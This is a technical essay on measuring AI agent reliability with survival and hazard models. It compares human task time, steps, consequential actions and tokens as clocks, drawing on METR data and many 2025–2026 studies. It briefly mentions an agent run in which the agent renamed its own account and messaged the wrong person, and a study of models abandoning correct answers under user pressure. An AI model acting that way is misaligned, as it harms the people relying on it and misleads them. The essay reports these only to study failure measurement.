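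Hamilton's shape estimates are only lower bounds on the shape within a task. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and different frailties, a Weibull fit to the results gave a shape of 0.53, which Hamilton would have read as a clearly falling hazard. Adding more tasks would make the curve more precise but wouldn't show whether the hazard falls within tasks or only differs between them.

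### What repeated runs add

Running an agent several times on the same task shows how much the tasks differ. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that its GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had a 50% chance of success in each run on every task, it would be expected to succeed in all six runs on only 1.6% of them.

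Zhao uses the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed. For a four-hour task in the table, it is the average of 67.0% squared and 1.8% squared, which is 22.5%. That equals the chance of a single success on an eight-hour task. The match follows from the constant hazard: requiring two successes doubles the cumulative hazard, and so does doubling the length of the task. If *k* were 2, doubling the length would quadruple the cumulative hazard, so a task only 1.41 times as long would match. In general,

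chance that two runs both succeed at length *t* = *S*(2^(1/*k*) · *t*).

The horizontal gap between the two curves therefore reveals *k*, provided that the runs are independent once the task is fixed.

Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data, which share many tasks. Among models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the main analysis found *k* significantly above 1 for all five in the older release and for nine of the ten in the newer. For GPT-5 in the newer release, *k* was estimated at about 2.2. Across 626 combinations of model and method, no 95% interval lay entirely in the range that implies a falling hazard. An anonymous paper that Zhao discusses independently reached a similar result. This evidence suggests that the hazard rises during a task, contrary to Hamilton's reading.

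The finding is fragile, though. When Zhao kept only the tasks with human times that METR had measured rather than estimated, *k* was significantly above 1 for three of the five models in the older release and none of the ten in the newer. Runs that fail together, for example because they share faulty infrastructure, would also make *k* look too large. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches. *k* was still significantly above 1 for all five models in the older release and for three of the five newer-release models with enough such pairs.

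### The prefix assumption

All of these estimates still compare tasks of different lengths. They can show how the hazard changes during a run only if we assume that the first part of a long task is as hard as it would be on its own. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. Under it, the first hour of an eight-hour programming project carries the same risk as a comparable one-hour project. This is doubtful, because the longer project may begin with a longer specification and more code to read.

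Data like METR's usually can't settle the matter. Zhao proves that if the success rate never rises with task length, a single survival curve can always fit the final results perfectly, as though each task were the beginning of the next longer one. This holds even if the early steps of long tasks were much harder than those of short ones. Some patterns, such as a higher success rate on longer tasks, would contradict the assumption, but extra difficulty early in long tasks usually just makes the curve steeper.

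Zhao therefore built tasks with identical beginnings. The model gets a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step, it multiplies the current value by the next number in the first list and adds the next number in the second. Every value stays between 0 and 9, and a program can check each step. The first 24 steps of a 48-step task have the same numbers and answers as the 24-step task.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did 100 such chains eight times at each length. It got the same first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when it had 48. The model did better on the short version for 65 chains, worse for 17 and equally well for 18. Later experiments with new chains found gaps of 9.5 to 14 percentage points. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b was better at the task, so Zhao tested it on 48 and 96 steps,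 and the gap on the first 48 was 31.5 points.

The extra failures in Qwen3-8B came late in the steps shared by both task lengths. With the developer's recommended settings, the two lengths were level after 6 steps, two percentage points apart after 18 and 12.8 points apart after 24. Among runs that were correct up to step 18, 1.8% failed in the next six steps if the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% if it continued to step 48.

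A longer task has longer lists in the prompt and requires the model to produce more values. To separate these two differences, Zhao added versions with an extra sentence telling the model to output only the first half of the values, including one with full-length lists and another with short ones.

| Part of the gap, in percentage points | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lists in the prompt | 11.5 | 16.9 |
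| More steps requested | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| The extra sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

The longer lists accounted for the largest part of the effect on both models. For Qwen3-8B, they added only 144 tokens to the prompt, far less than the input lengths at which researchers usually look for such problems. They also made the model write 42% more text, so the harm may have come from finding the right entry in a longer list or from the longer reasoning.

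The effect of requesting more steps is less clear. For Qwen3-8B, it was indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from −3.5 to 5.8 points. For gpt-oss-20b, it was clearly positive, and was still 8.2 points when Zhao excluded runs with no readable answer. For both models, the comparison also removes the extra sentence, so it does not perfectly isolate the effect of the number of steps.

The hazard rose within runs. If the average hazard had not risen, the chance of getting 48 steps right would have been at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, it was below that square by an average of 49.5 percentage points across the chains. This comparison uses steps 24 and 48 of the same runs, so it doesn't need the prefix assumption, but it shows a rise in only some of the chains. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th value and set the remaining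 steps as a fresh task, its failure rate fell back to about that of a short task. The fresh start also removed the earlier reasoning and shortened the lists, so either could explain the recovery.

Success rates on whole tasks therefore combine a hazard that rises during the run with extra difficulty from the task's length. In one of the Qwen3-8B experiments, the estimated shape parameter was 7.45 using final outcomes alone and 4.20 using the steps within the runs. Zhao is more confident in the direction of that gap than in its size.

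The arithmetic experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail badly even when the early steps are identical, so it needs evidence in each new setting. But arithmetic chains are very different from agent work, both models are small and used no tools, and nobody has shown that METR's longer tasks have harder beginnings. Zhao suggests that test designers record whether each run is still correct at a few fixed checkpoints, and write tasks of different lengths that start the same way.

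### Where human task time works

Human task time is still a useful measure of difficulty. It is external in Duchesne's sense because METR sets it independently of the agent's run. An agent can't change its score by splitting its work into smaller steps or writing more text. Researchers can therefore compare models that work at quite different speeds or were released years apart.

The trend over time is also more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

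The longest tasks are the hardest to time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote that the human times for long tasks were more often guesses. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to a note from METR (2026), other reasonable choices of curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

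Human task time is best suited to questions such as whether an agent is likely to complete a self-contained programming job that would take a new freelancer three hours. It is less informative when success is a matter of judgement. METR's November update included some such tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

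An open-ended job, such as running a shop or answering a company's email, has no defined end and so no obvious human completion time. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because different people could do them in parallel. A month of customer email could be counted as one 160-hour task or as 1,920 five-minute tasks. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon and a Weibull shape of 0.6, treating the month as one task gives a 13% chance of finishing it without a failure. Treating each email as a separate task gives a 2.1% chance of failure per email, and practically no chance of a month without a failure. With a constant hazard, the chance of a failure-free month would be 1.6% either way, but the evidence for a constant hazard is weak.

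Neither description fits well. The emails are separate tasks, but they are not independent, because the agent may carry notes and mistakes from one to the next. For some jobs, human task time adds no information, because someone who has to watch a server until Monday will take until Monday however much there is to do.

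## Steps and actions

A step count measures what the agent does once it is running, unlike human task time, which measures the job before the agent starts. Each step involves a decision that can go wrong, so steps seem a natural unit of exposure to risk. Faster chips or a busy server don't change the count, so it avoids the main flaw of processor time.

With steps as the unit, it is easy to see how much a small gain in accuracy is worth. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, assume that a model gets each step right with a constant probability *p* and never corrects a mistake. The number of steps at which its chance of a flawless record falls to *s* is then

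*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

When *s* is 50%, *H* is the half-life. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.5% doubles it from 69 steps to 138, though a test of single steps would barely detect the half-point increase.

### Estimating the hazard at each step

The usual tool for step counts is the discrete-time hazard model. The analyst turns each run into a table with one row per step, and marks the row 1 if the agent failed at that step and 0 if it did not. The rows stop at the first failure. An agent that fails at step 3 contributes 0, 0, 1, and an agent that survives a 20-step test contributes twenty zeros, so censored runs keep their proper weight. The analyst then fits an ordinary logistic regression to all the rows:

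ln(*h*ᵢ(*t*) / (1 − *h*ᵢ(*t*))) = *α*ₜ + *β*·*X*ᵢ.

Here *h*ᵢ(*t*) is the hazard of run *i* at step *t*, and *X*ᵢ describes the run's conditions, such as the model and prompt. Each step has its own constant *α*ₜ, so the hazard can rise, fall or jump without the analyst choosing a curve in advance. A condition shifts the log-odds of failure by the same amount at every step, and *e*^*β* is its odds ratio.

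Bogdanov and colleagues fitted this model to their 84,540 runs of the marshmallow test. At any given step, the odds of claiming the reward were 8.65 times as high for agents told to act as a child as for agents told to act as an adult. That odds ratio would raise a 1% hazard per step to 8%, cutting the chance of lasting 20 steps from 82% to 19%. Whether agents could see what others were choosing made no measurable difference.

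All eight models share one set of *α*ₜ in this regression, so it can make one model riskier than another throughout but can't make their hazards peak at different times. The survival curves showed that kind of difference. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly failed early, and Llama 3.1 8B had two peaks. Giving each model its own *α*ₜ would fix this, but it would require many failures per model, and only 15 of the 13,780 failures that the researchers classified came from GPT-4o-mini.

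*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applies related methods to conversations. A model first answers a question correctly, and then a user presses it to change its answer in up to eight follow-up messages. The first inconsistent answer is the failure, and a conversation with no inconsistent answer in all eight turns is censored. The data cover nine models and 36,951 turns. The paper uses the same definition of the hazard but fits several other survival models that let the risk depend on how the conversation unfolds.

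Li and colleagues conclude that the risk of failure is not constant, and their test data support this. Of 140 conversations, 88 failed, on average at turn 5.7. If the hazard were constant and the same share failed, the average would be about turn 3.9, so the risk seems to rise. But the follow-ups apply eight kinds of pressure, including emotional appeals and appeals to expert opinion, so a late turn may be risky because of what the user writes there. Li and colleagues also found that an abrupt change in meaning from one prompt to the next sharply increased the hazard. An agent's step number is also tied to what happens at that step, since the fiftieth step of a coding job is more likely to involve testing or submitting the work than reading the instructions.

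### Testing the geometric law

If each step has the same hazard *h*, the probability of success falls geometrically with the number of steps *n*, as (1 − *h*)^*n*. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls this "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested how success falls with task length, using nine models and 10,664 runs. Three of the four families of artificial tasks give the model a series of operations to carry out, such as updates to account balances. In the fourth, the model follows a hidden chain of nodes and must call a tool at each node to find the next, so it can't plan the route in advance. Mittal compared three curves for each of the 36 combinations of model and task family. These were a geometric curve, where each extra step multiplies the success rate by the same factor, a straight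 line, and a cliff, where success stays high up to some length and then collapses. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations.

This is weaker support than it sounds, because no curve with a gradually rising or falling hazard was among the candidates. The tool-using task, which is the closest to real agent work, also looks more like a cliff. These are the results for the three models that did best at eight steps:

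| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | Geometric prediction for 16, from the result at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |

Each figure appears to rest on only about 15 runs, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 76% to 13%. The models were already old when the study was done, so the shape of the decline is more interesting than the success rates. That shape may partly reflect early steps being harder in longer tasks, as Zhao found in arithmetic chains.

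Mittal found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This is further, though weak, evidence that the hazard rises within a run, because the averages seem to include steps taken after the first mistake, and a hazard rate counts only runs that have not yet failed. The models rarely recovered from a mistake, so accuracy would have fallen along the run even if the hazard had been constant.

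Mittal's forecasts for longer jobs don't follow from the geometric law either. At the average accuracy of 61% per step, the law gives a 2% chance of getting through eight steps, but the forecast is 42%. Averaging the separate curves of many models and tasks could produce such a figure, because a few nearly perfect combinations would raise the average.

### What an average over models can hide

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, report that success falls faster than the geometric law predicts. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, in 23,392 runs. Their test treats medium tasks as twice as long as short ones and long tasks as four times as long. Qwen3 30B, for example, solved 75.8% of the short tasks, so the law predicts that it would solve 33% of the long tasks (0.758⁴), but it solved only 22.2%.

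The averages over all ten models give a different picture:

| | Medium tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the average short-task success rate (76.3%) | 58.2% | 33.9% |
| Average of the ten models' separate predictions | 62.1% | 45.6% |
| Actual average success rate | 59.8% | 50.5% |

On long tasks the models did much better than the 33.9% that the law predicts for a single average model. Most of that gap comes from averaging across models. Strong models keep succeeding as tasks get longer, and the weakest models' success rates are already too low to fall much further, so the average of ten geometric curves falls more slowly than one geometric curve for the average model. Applying the law to each model separately predicts 45.6%, which is the fair comparison. Actual success was still higher, and eight of the ten models beat their own predictions, though six fell short of theirs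 on medium tasks.

Qwen3 30B is therefore one of only two exceptions on the long tasks, and its shortfall is uncertain. Its short-task success rate has a margin of error of 8.6 percentage points, so the prediction, which is the fourth power of that rate, ranges from 20% to 51%.

As with METR's data, a mix of easy and hard tasks can also slow the decline for a single model, even if the hazard is constant on every task. A faster decline would be more informative, because a mix of constant hazards can't produce one unless long tasks are harder per step than short ones.

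The task lengths in this test are also rough. Khanal and colleagues sorted tasks by how long they take a person: up to five minutes for short tasks, and between 30 minutes and two hours for long ones. Their sample software tasks take an agent about 4–6 steps when short and 15–25 when long, which fits the factor of four. But document tasks that take a person 45–60 minutes may require only 4–8 tool calls, hardly more than a short task. The average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.57 on long ones for software, but only from 0.74 to 0.66 for documents. This pattern is expected if risk builds up per step rather than per human minute, and it is some of the better evidence for using steps as the time scale.

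Khanal and colleagues explain the faster decline they report by saying that an agent that has made one mistake tends to make more, but such clustering of errors would slow the decline. If each of ten steps has a 10% chance of an error, 35% of runs are flawless when errors are independent, but 90% are when the errors always occur together in the same tenth of runs. Success falls faster than geometrically only if the risk of a first error rises as a run goes on, or if longer tasks are harder per step.

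Their data give some support to the second possibility. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it completed the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones, and DeepSeek V3's share rose from 2% to 11%. Long tasks may have larger first subtasks, but either way the start of a long task is not equivalent to a short task.

### Mistakes that stay in the record

Sinha and colleagues studied what happens after a mistake. They gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes by turn 15.

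Sinha and colleagues score each addition relative to the model's previous total, so an early mistake doesn't automatically make later answers wrong. Accuracy still fell over successive turns. To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones with a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The researchers call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model that reads its own mistakes tends to make more of them.

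If any wrong answer counts as failure, self-conditioning can't affect the hazard rate, because a run that has not failed contains no mistakes to imitate. The hazard at turn 100 is then the error rate at that turn given an error-free history. With such a history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so their hazard per turn rose. For three much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3, the hazard at turn 100 was still close to zero.

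But most definitions of failure tolerate small mistakes. Two agents may both still be running at step 100, one with no mistakes and the other with ten, and self-conditioning gives the second a higher hazard. The step count doesn't capture this difference, so steps are not an ideal scale for such agents. The problem may be smaller for models that reason before they answer, since Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong.

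An agent's half-life also depends on how often it repairs its errors. If an agent makes an error at 2% of its steps and never notices, its half-life is 34 steps. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, its half-life is 346 steps at the same error rate. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* that long runs fail more because the agent can't see its first error than because errors are frequent. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. Something flagged a problem in 31% of them, but no response fully removed the error. A sample of failed runs understates how often agents recover, because runs with successful repairs are less likely to be in it.

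### What counts as a step

In the marshmallow experiment, a step ends when the agent decides to wait or to claim the reward. Before deciding, the agent may use a tool to ask itself up to three questions, and these calls don't advance the clock. Requiring agents to use the tool raised the odds of claiming the reward at each step by 10%. But if agents without the requirement asked themselves nothing, the requirement at least doubled the number of model calls per step, and the risk per call fell by almost half. In that case, whether the requirement made agents more or less reliable depends on whether risk is measured per step or per call.

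Model calls can also contain very different amounts of work. When Sinha and colleagues asked for many additions in one reply, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could handle 432. Splitting the same number of additions over more or fewer turns changed the results, with no consistent pattern across model families. Mittal, by contrast, found that success declined at about the same rate whether the operations arrived one per turn or all in a single prompt, although success was lower from the start with the single prompt. The number of operations may therefore be a better guide to risk than the number of turns, but it is not the only factor.

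Scaffolds multiply these differences. Suppose a job involves reading 12 files, editing three and running the tests twice, and that three scaffolds around the same model each fail at 5% of such jobs:

| Scaffold | Steps in its log | Hazard per step |
|---|---|---|
| Makes one tool call per model call | 17 | 0.30% |
| Batches the reads in one model call and the edits in another | 4 | 1.27% |
| Hands the whole job to a sub-agent and logs one step | 1 | 5% |

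All three are equally reliable, but their hazards per step differ by a factor of up to 17. Retries also affect the step count. If a tool call is malformed, one scaffold may repeat it without logging another step, while another returns the error to the model and logs two steps. Counting every tool call, including retries and calls by sub-agents, would give 17 steps for each of the three scaffolds in the table. This would not solve the problem completely, because an agent can also write a script that reads all 12 files in one call.

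Even with an agreed definition of a step, some steps are riskier than others. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates a coding agent's chance of still solving its task at points along a failed run by continuing the run many times from each point. Across 60 runs, the decisive step came, at the median, 27% of the way through. In nine runs the agent lost the task within the first five steps, and in nine others only at the last step, when it submitted its work or ran out of budget. The chance of success fell gradually in some runs, while in others much of it was lost at once. A constant hazard per step would average many nearly harmless steps with a few dangerous ones, and it would change with the proportion of each.

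### Failing agents take more steps

A step count also depends on how well the run is going. Wang and colleagues distinguish the length a task requires from the length an agent takes, since repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into one of eighty. Sinha and colleagues' survey of agent failures notes "an endless loop of query reformulation" in one shopping agent. Steps are thus partly an internal measure in Duchesne's sense, because they reflect the agent's condition as well as its workload.

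This can make a worse agent look better. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 jobs, succeed at 50 of them in 20 steps each, and fail at the other 50. Agent C stops after 10 steps when it fails, so it has 50 failures in 1,500 total steps, a rate of 3.3% per step. Agent D continues without making progress until step 80, so it has 50 failures in 5,000 total steps, a rate of 1%. D is no more reliable than C and wastes far more steps, but its failure rate per step is less than a third of C's.

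The scaffold's rules for stopping a run have the same effect. Khanal and colleagues had their software abort a run if the agent made the same tool call with the same inputs three times within six steps. The agent that renamed its own account had no such limit, and the 81 turns it spent waiting count as survival if the failure is dated to the end of the run. Dating the failure to the original fault excludes those turns but requires someone to find the fault.

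Successful runs also distort pooled hazard rates, because they leave the sample when they finish. Suppose half of an agent's jobs are easy, with 20 steps and a hazard of 0.1% per step, and half are hard, with 80 steps and a hazard of 1% per step. Around step 20 the average hazard is about 0.5%. After that only hard jobs remain, so the average jumps to 1%. An analyst who pools the jobs would conclude that the agent deteriorates after 20 steps, although its hazard is constant within each job. If easy and hard jobs were the same length, pooling would make the hazard appear to fall instead.

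Comparing repeated runs of the same model on the same task avoids this mistake. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (EsfandyariDoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) recommends such comparisons for software that tries to predict failures during a run. A predictor may score well across many tasks just by recognising the hard ones, without detecting anything wrong in a particular run.

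A more thorough solution is to count the steps a task requires instead of the steps the agent takes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) defines a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of effective actions needed to complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a shopping site has an intrinsic horizon of eight, however many attempts an agent makes. By this measure, agents C and D have done the same amount of work and failed equally often.

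The number of steps a task requires, like human task time, is measured outside the agent's run, so it can't by itself show when during the run the agent failed. It tracks the agent's work more closely than human time does, as the document tasks show. But counting the required steps means working out the best solution to each task, which is easy for a shopping errand and perhaps impossible for a month of running a shop.

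### Counting only consequential actions

In the run with the renamed account, only two of the 98 actions, the renaming and the message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. Wang and colleagues point out that these two are the ones that matter. One could therefore count only consequential actions, such as sending an email, making a payment, deleting a shared file or changing someone's permissions.

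Such a count excludes rereading, waiting and most looping, so a stuck agent no longer seems safer the longer it stays stuck. It also differs less between scaffolds, since batching file reads doesn't change the number of emails sent. Repeating a web search is harmless and adds nothing to the count, but Wang and colleagues note that an agent restored from a saved state can repeat a payment it has already made, which should count as a second payment. Like a rate in Musa's natural units, a rate of unauthorised payments per thousand payments is also meaningful to the person who has to approve the system.

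However, this clock can stop. In the run with the renamed account, it stayed at two while the agent was failing to deliver the server. It is unsuitable for failures of omission, in which the harm comes from what the agent does not do. Current test data would also be of little use on this scale. In 92 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, no action touched a shared or outside system, so nearly all of those agents would have failed at age zero.

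The count also leaves out the steps in which most faults begin. In 71 of the 95 runs, the fault affected the agent's plans or its beliefs about the task before it affected the agent's actions. An email sent after 50 steps of muddled research is probably riskier than one sent after two, yet each adds one to the count. The count doesn't reflect the size of an action either, since a single command may delete one file or a thousand.

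A combined scale may work better than either count alone. In Duchesne's linear form, an agent's age could be

*φ* = ordinary steps + *w* × consequential actions.

If an ordinary step carries a hazard of 0.0005 and a consequential action 0.01, then *w* is 20, and sending an email adds as much to the run's age as 20 ordinary steps. The run with the renamed account would have an age of 136: 96 for its ordinary steps and 40 for its two consequential actions. Nobody has yet estimated such a weight for agents. An estimate would require many failures, in runs that mix the two kinds of action in different proportions.

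## Tokens and context fill

A step may be a one-line reply or a pass through a whole code repository, and a step count gives both the same weight. A token count can reflect this difference, but the term has two meanings. It can mean the tokens the model writes, including any reasoning before its answer, or the tokens it processes, which are all those it reads and writes, added up over all its calls. People also confuse both with context fill, the amount of text in the context window at a given moment.

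The number of tokens processed is usually by far the largest of these counts. In a coding agent, each model call receives the whole conversation so far, as *FlowPlan* (2026) describes, so the model rereads the earlier steps each time. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, 200 from the model and 800 from its tools. After 100 steps, the model has written 20,000 tokens and its context holds 100,000, but it has processed about 5 million.

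Tokens written and tokens processed never decrease during a run, so either can serve as a clock. Context fill is unsuitable because it falls whenever an agent replaces its history with a summary. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both do this from time to time. Agents can also summarise before the window is full. *Slipstream* (2026) cites advice from Anthropic to summarise at 5,000–20,000 tokens for some workloads and 50,000–100,000 for more complex ones. An agent whose context repeatedly grows to 100,000 tokens and shrinks to 20,000 passes 60,000 many times, so a fill of 60,000 tokens does not show how far the run has progressed. Fill should instead enter the hazard model as a variable that changes during the run and may raise or lower the risk at each step.

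### Why the hazard per token seems to fall

If each step adds *c* tokens and the scaffold keeps them all, the model handles about *c*·*n* tokens at step *n*. The total after *n* steps is

*u* = *c*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *c*·*n*(*n* + 1)/2 ≈ *c*·*n*²/2,

so twice as many steps means about four times as many tokens processed. Turned round, *n* ≈ √(2*u*/*c*). If the hazard per step is a constant *h*, the cumulative hazard is *h*·*n*, or in tokens processed

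*H*(*u*) = *h*·√(2*u*/*c*) = (*u*/*s*)^(1/2), with *s* = *c*/(2*h*²).

Survival plotted against tokens processed follows a Weibull curve with a shape of 1/2, so the hazard per token falls steeply. With a hazard per step of *h* = 0.001 and a context that grows by *c* = 1,000 tokens per step, the hazard per million tokens processed is 0.1 at step 10, 0.01 at step 100 and 0.001 at step 1,000. It falls because the agent reads more text at each step, while the hazard per step stays the same.

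Because the total number of tokens processed grows with the square of the number of steps, measuring time in tokens instead of steps halves the Weibull shape parameter. A hazard that rises moderately per step, with a shape between 1 and 2, can therefore appear to fall per token processed.

exe.dev's *expensively quadratic* describes a coding session that cost about $12.93, in which rereading stored history made up half the cost by 27,500 tokens and 87% at the end. The law is only approximate because every call also includes fixed instructions and tool descriptions. If those take up 20,000 tokens, they account for most of the tokens processed over the first 40 steps, and the shape drifts from about 1 towards 1/2.

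The law does not hold at all when a scaffold summarizes its history. Suppose one scaffold keeps the full history in a million-token window, while another summarizes the history down to 20,000 tokens whenever it reaches 100,000. Both use the same model and have a hazard of 0.001 per step.

| Steps taken | Chance of no failure yet | Tokens processed, full history | Tokens processed, with summaries |
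|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 0.055 million | 0.055 million |
| 100 | 90.5% | 5 million | 5 million |
| 300 | 74.1% | 45 million | 17 million |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 500 million | 60 million |

After the first summary, the second scaffold processes an average of about 60,000 tokens per step, however long the run lasts. Tokens processed then grow in proportion to steps, and the shape parameter returns to about 1. An analyst who plots failures against tokens processed would find a falling hazard for the first scaffold and a roughly constant one for the second. Over 1,000 steps, the scaffold with summaries would also seem about eight times as risky per token, even though the two are equally reliable per step.

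Tokens processed would be the right clock if the hazard at each step were proportional to the amount of text the model reads at that step. The hazard per step would then rise linearly (a Weibull shape of 2), which under the square law is a constant hazard per token. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes a similar model for long chains of reasoning, in which the error rate per step is a baseline plus a term that grows by about 0.001 with each step. Agents would behave this way only if longer inputs caused proportionally more errors.

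### Comparing token counts between models

Tokens are a practical time scale. Providers charge by the token, so almost every agent's logs include token counts. *TokenCast* (2026), a method for forecasting an agent's token use, takes its counts of input, output and reasoning tokens from the provider's records, which include retries that a step count may miss. Tokens also roughly track computation and cost. An operator who allows 10 million tokens per job needs to know how likely the agent is to fail before it reaches that limit.

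Token counts are a poor way to compare models, however, because models can differ in their tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Opus 4.7's tokenizer turns the same text into 1.0–1.35 times as many tokens as before. For Claude Sonnet 5, he cites an increase of about 30% over Sonnet 4.6. If a new tokenizer adds 30% to every count and nothing else changes, the hazard per token falls by 23%.

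Reasoning effort distorts the comparison far more. Suppose an agent fails at 10% of its jobs when it writes 2,000 tokens per job, and at 5% when its operator sets it to reason for longer and it writes 20,000. Its failure rate per job halves, but its hazard per token falls by a factor of about 20.

The number of tokens a model writes per step can also change during a run. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7, migration advice* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Opus 4.7 reasons for longer at high effort, especially late in an agent's run. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found the opposite in Qwen3.5-27B. A few hundred tokens of distracting text shortened its reasoning by 18%, and longer prompts shortened it by half. If the hazard per step is constant, the hazard per token would therefore appear to fall during a run for a model that behaves like Opus 4.7 and rise for one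 that behaves like Qwen.

Outsiders often can't read a model's reasoning, because developers of closed models release only a summary of it. An analyst may be able to get the number of hidden tokens from the provider's records, but can't find the token at which the reasoning went wrong.

Analysts also disagree about how to count text the model has already read. Providers store, or cache, the processed history and charge less to reuse it. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) puts the discounted price at typically about a tenth of the price of fresh input, and therefore reports fresh tokens and cache reads separately. *FlowPlan* notes that caching lowers the price but not the number of tokens processed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of how coding agents repair bugs that need changes in several places, found that cache reads were 96% of Claude Code's input, so leaving them out would shrink the input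 count by a factor of 25.

The choice of which tokens to count could even change which runs look longer. In the same study, Claude Code's failed repairs used 110.5% more cache-read tokens than its successful ones, but 69.4% fewer new input tokens.

Like step count, token count partly reflects how well a run is going. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. Total tokens differed by up to 30 times between runs on the same problem. When the researchers ranked each model's four runs on a problem by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The expensive runs were more likely to view and edit the same files repeatedly.

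Models also differ in how many tokens they use on problems they fail to solve. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on the 100 problems that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved, whereas Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. Those extra tokens lower Kimi-K2's failure rate per token, just as pointless extra steps made agent D look better in the previous section.

Human task time doesn't reliably predict token use either. Of the problems that experts expected to take a person under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

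### Whether long inputs cause errors

To measure the effect of length alone, an experimenter has to lengthen the input without making the task harder. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, yet its accuracy on such problems fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also dropped when the filler was only blank space, and even when the researchers masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the problem.

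The size of the effect varied widely. With blank space as filler, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 percentage points on any task and nothing on one, while Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice problems. Both models are now old. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) also kept their tasks simple while varying the input length, and they describe the decline as "surprising and non-uniform". Their employer, Chroma, sells software that retrieves relevant text, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

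*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested newer models on logic problems in which the model reads a list of rules and facts and decides whether a statement follows from them. Problems that need more inferences also need longer lists, and in the original test the number of inferences and the length of the list had a correlation of 0.97. A regression on those results attributed nearly all the errors to list length.

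The researchers then asked questions of different depths about the same lists, so that length no longer depended on depth. Now both mattered, to a comparable degree. Average accuracy for four open models was as follows:

| Inferences needed | Accuracy with a short list | Tokens in the short list | Accuracy with a list of about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% |
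| 8 | 84.3% | 1,329 | 74.7% |

Steps and tokens rise together in most runs, so anyone who runs a regression on ordinary agent logs can easily attribute the effect of one to the other.

The table gives some support to using tokens processed as the time scale. When no inferences were needed, a list about 20 times as long produced about 17 times as many errors, which is close to proportional. But the added text consisted of rules and facts of the same kind as the ones the model needed, so the increase in errors may have come from the number of competing items rather than the number of tokens.

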